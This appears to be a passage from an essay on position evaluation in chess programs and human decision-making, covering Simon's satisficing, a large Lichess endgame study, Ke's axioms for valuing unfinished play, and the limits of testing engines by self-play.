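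Simon gives the example of a chess player choosing White's 20th move. Some of the positions that could arise by the 30th move are clearly won for White. The player picks a move that leads to one of these if Black replies in a certain way, then considers Black's other replies. If they all lead to positions the player also recognises as won, the player makes the move, and otherwise tries another. Simon worked through two middlegame positions this way. Eight moves by each side allow about 10<sup>24</sup> variations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 in each position.

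Simon compared this with a general evaluation function with values from −1 to +1. His method needs much less subtle judgement, because the player only has to notice when a won position has become a drawn or lost one. But it works best when clearly won positions are within reach, and Simon accepted that a general evaluation function might be suitable in the opening. There, the player could lower the aspiration level to "slightly better for White", and lower it again if no move met that. A player with enough of these levels would have something very like a score.

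With such a coarse payoff, a player may never make progress in a won position, such as the king and rook ending. Simon mentions that a player who finds a forced mate usually plays it without looking for another. This is harmless because a forced mate is already a complete plan.

Alpha-beta search also stops at the first good enough reply, but it calculates its threshold from moves it has already examined, so stopping early doesn't make its choice worse. Simon's aspiration level comes from experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. He used the example of a house sale to show that a person could in principle calculate the best level. The seller should refuse any offer below the price they can expect by waiting, but calculating that price requires the probabilities of all future offers. Most sellers instead start with a high price and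 adjust it.

### A test of satisficing in chess endgames

*Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2024) tested Simon's 1955 idea on millions of online chess games. In its model, a player estimates the value of each move with some error, which is larger for more complex moves. A satisficing player examines the moves in random order and plays the first that seems good enough, while a maximising player compares several moves and plays the one that seems best.

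The two kinds of player react differently when one winning move becomes more complex. Suppose that three moves win, that each seems to be worth 1 on average, and that a satisficing player accepts anything that seems to be worth more than 0. The errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, so each move is equally likely to be chosen. If the standard deviation for move A rises to 2, the probabilities become:

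| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing player | 23.6% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Maximising player | 44.5% | 27.7% | 27.7% |

The satisficing player more often mistakes A for a bad move and goes on to the next. The maximising player more often overestimates A, and so plays it instead of B or C. (The maximising player will also underestimate A more often, but that matters less with two other moves to choose from.)

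Salant and Spenkuch took rated games played on Lichess between 2013 and August 2020 and used tablebases to find the true value of every move in positions with up to six pieces. They kept about 237,000 players with a lot of endgame experience, and only positions in which at least one move won and at least one didn't. This left 227 million decisions, with 4.6 billion legal moves in total. On average, 15.5 of the 20.6 legal moves in a position won, and players chose a move that gave up the win about 6 per cent of the time.

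They measured a move's complexity by its depth, the number of moves to mate, and its width, the number of replies the opponent has. To check that these measures matter, they asked 3,966 online players to judge whether a given move won, drew or lost in each of 25 positions. The median participant answered 15 correctly, earning a lottery ticket for each, and answers were less accurate for moves of greater depth or width.

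In the Lichess games, players were less likely to choose a winning move if it was more complex. An increase of one standard deviation in depth lowered the move's share by 13.9 percentage points. More importantly, the other winning moves were played more often, as expected if players satisfice. This held for both measures, in small sets of moves, and in games with long time limits. Salant and Spenkuch also tested 61,337 players individually and rejected maximisation for more than 80 per cent of them.

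One objection is that players may prefer quick wins, which would make deeper moves less attractive as well as harder to judge. Salant and Spenkuch address this with two further tests. The first used positions where every winning move needed at least 50 moves to mate, so players could hardly have compared the distances. The second compared moves of equal depth but different width. The original result held in both. At equal depth, moves of greater width lead to slightly quicker wins in practice, so a preference for quick wins should have produced the opposite result in the second test.

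Another explanation, which the test doesn't rule out, is that players maximise a heuristic score. Shannon's formula rewards a player for leaving the opponent few legal moves, and many people follow similar advice in endgames, where the winning side has to confine the enemy king. A player who maximised such a score would also favour other winning moves when one left the opponent more replies. The test assumes that extra replies make a move harder to judge without making it look worse. It is still strong evidence that players don't simply compare rough estimates of won, drawn and lost.

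### How economists value unfinished play

Economists who model limited foresight face the same problem as chess programmers, since a player who can see only a few steps ahead has to value whatever lies beyond. Philippe Jehiel's 1995 model avoids the problem by using repeated games, in which players receive a payoff in every round. Each player maximises the average payoff over the rounds they can foresee and ignores the rest. This wouldn't work in chess, because the only payoff comes at the end of the game.

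Ke (2019), in *Boundedly rational backward induction*, asked what form the value of unfinished play must take if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms. The model has one decision maker and no opponent. The decision maker sees *κ* steps ahead perfectly and takes the maximum there, as a program does on its own turns. Beyond that, a choice among *n* branches with values *u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u<sub>n</sub>* is worth

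*f*<sup>−1</sup>((*f*(*u*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *f*(*u<sub>n</sub>*))/*n*),

where *f* is a continuous, strictly increasing function. With *f*(*u*) = *u* this is the ordinary average, which gives a one-player version of Abramson's average over random play. Other choices of *f* give more weight to the good branches or to the bad ones. If the branches are worth 0, 1 and 5, the unfinished choice might have any of these values:

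| How the decision maker values the choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Full foresight (the maximum) | 5.0 |
| Average of the best and the worst branch | 2.5 |
| Ke's formula with *f*(*u*) = *u* | 2.0 |
| Ke's formula with *f*(*u*) = √*u* | 1.2 |

The second row is a rule from a model by Rampal, which Ke describes. The last row suits a person who dislikes not knowing what they will do later. Ke calls this dislike unpredictability aversion and shows that it increases as *f* becomes more concave.

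Ke's main axioms for the part beyond the horizon are easy to state:

- Improving any branch makes the whole choice better, even if it is not the best branch.
- If one set of branches is better than another, a choice among all of them is worth something in between.
- An outcome counts for more if it has fewer alternatives beside it.

To see what the last axiom means, let a win be worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and let *f*(*u*) = *u*. One branch offers a win or a loss, and the other offers only a draw. Both are worth 0.5, so the whole is worth 0.5. If the win and the draw are swapped, the branches are worth 0.25 and 1, and the whole is worth 0.625, although the same three outcomes are available.

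The person's choices fit the formula if and only if these axioms and some technical conditions hold. The choices then determine *κ* uniquely and, once the utility scale is fixed, also determine *f* apart from its zero and unit.

In the model, as in game programs, plans change along the way. Suppose a decision maker sees one step ahead and values any choice beyond that at the ordinary average of its options. They can take 1.8 at once or move to a second choice, where they can take 2 or move to a third choice among 0, 1.5 and 3. The third choice seems to be worth 1.5, so they move to the second choice planning to take 2. When they get there, they can see the 3 and go on to take it.

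The model requires unfinished play to be valued on the same scale as final results, because the decision maker may have to compare 2 for certain with an unfinished choice worth 1.5. The contempt factor in chess programs adjusts this kind of comparison. The axioms also imply that every bad option lowers the value of a choice. This raises the same objection as Abramson's random play when one of the options is an obvious checkmate.

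Using the formula also requires the value of every final outcome beyond the horizon, and a chess program can't list all those outcomes. Ke's theorem therefore restricts what the value of unfinished play could be but doesn't give a way to calculate it from the board.

### What the score is

Kaindl wrote in 1988 that there was "no satisfactory theory" of what the scores mean. He thought it was clear that they should rank positions by their strength for one side, but he found it rather problematic to express everything about a position in a single number with no measure of its reliability. Still, this simple scheme had worked better in practice than more complicated ones. People have since defended three accounts of it.

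On Good's account, a score is a rough expected utility. This account fits modern networks well because of how programmers train them. It also explains why a program can use its scores to make doubling-cube decisions, or adjust them when a draw isn't enough. It fits minimax search less well, because the value at the root isn't necessarily anyone's expected utility.

Others regard scores as a way of ordering positions. An ordering is enough for plain minimax search, but not for methods that use fixed margins or for Monte Carlo tree search. This view also leaves open which order is right, since even a program with perfect win, draw and loss values can be unable to tell which moves make progress.

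The third account includes no claim about what a single score means, only that the reason to prefer one evaluation function to another is that the program does better with it. Hyatt, for example, added a penalty for blocked pawns to Crafty with its human opponents in mind, not to describe the position better. A function's speed also counts on this account, though it has nothing to do with what a score means.

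The first two accounts describe what a score represents, and the third gives a reason for using it, so they conflict less than they seem to. But the third is incomplete without the others. A programmer who knew only that a function had won its test games would have no idea what to try next, and no reason to expect good play in positions unlike those in the tests. The belief that a score tracks the chance of winning provides both. That belief can also be tested, for instance by checking whether positions with a score of +1.00 are won half the time.

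### What the tests leave out

A version that beats its predecessor under test conditions might do worse against other opponents, with more time or from different openings. Self-play can miss flaws because both versions share most of their blind spots. If neither recognises a certain kind of fortress, a change that makes the problem worse may not lower the new version's score. Results can also be circular, with B beating A, C beating B and A beating C. Stockfish's record in independent tournaments suggests that most gains carry over to other strong engines, though they may not carry over to odds games against people.

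A more basic limit of testing is that it can miss rare mistakes. Suppose a change turns a win into a loss in one game out of 10,000 and has no other effect. It lowers the average result by 0.0001, or about 0.07 Elo points. By the earlier calculation, a test would need around 53 million games to detect this. If the change also made the program 2 Elo points stronger elsewhere, the developers would be right to accept it for tournaments, but their decision would be a poor guide for someone who cared mostly about the rare positions.

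Bounded optimality has the same limitation by definition, since a program is the best only for a given machine and set of environments. A designer therefore has to choose the environments carefully, but can't tell from the test results whether the choice was good.

The method also depends on a quick and exact measure of success. A chess game produces an undisputed result within minutes, and developers can repeat the experiment thousands of times from the same opening. Dennett's philosophy department has none of these advantages. Suppose it admits ten students a year and wants to know whether a new procedure raises the share who finish from 50 to 60 per cent. With the sequential test and 5 per cent error rates, it would need about 130 students on average if the procedure works. Admitting them would take 13 years, and the last students would need several more years to finish. Detecting an improvement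 of one percentage point would take more than a thousand years.

The department would also have to agree that finishing is the right measure. Selecting only cautious students with safe topics might raise the share who finish but lower the quality of the work. Chess programmers seldom have this problem, because the result of the game is what they care about.

Where testing is this slow, a decision maker has to rely more on reasons to think that a score measures something relevant. Simon made a related point about people who can't calculate the best aspiration level. They don't know what they'd give up by looking for more options or how to weigh one goal against another, so they can't work out which rule of thumb would serve them best, whereas a chess programmer can find out by playing the games.
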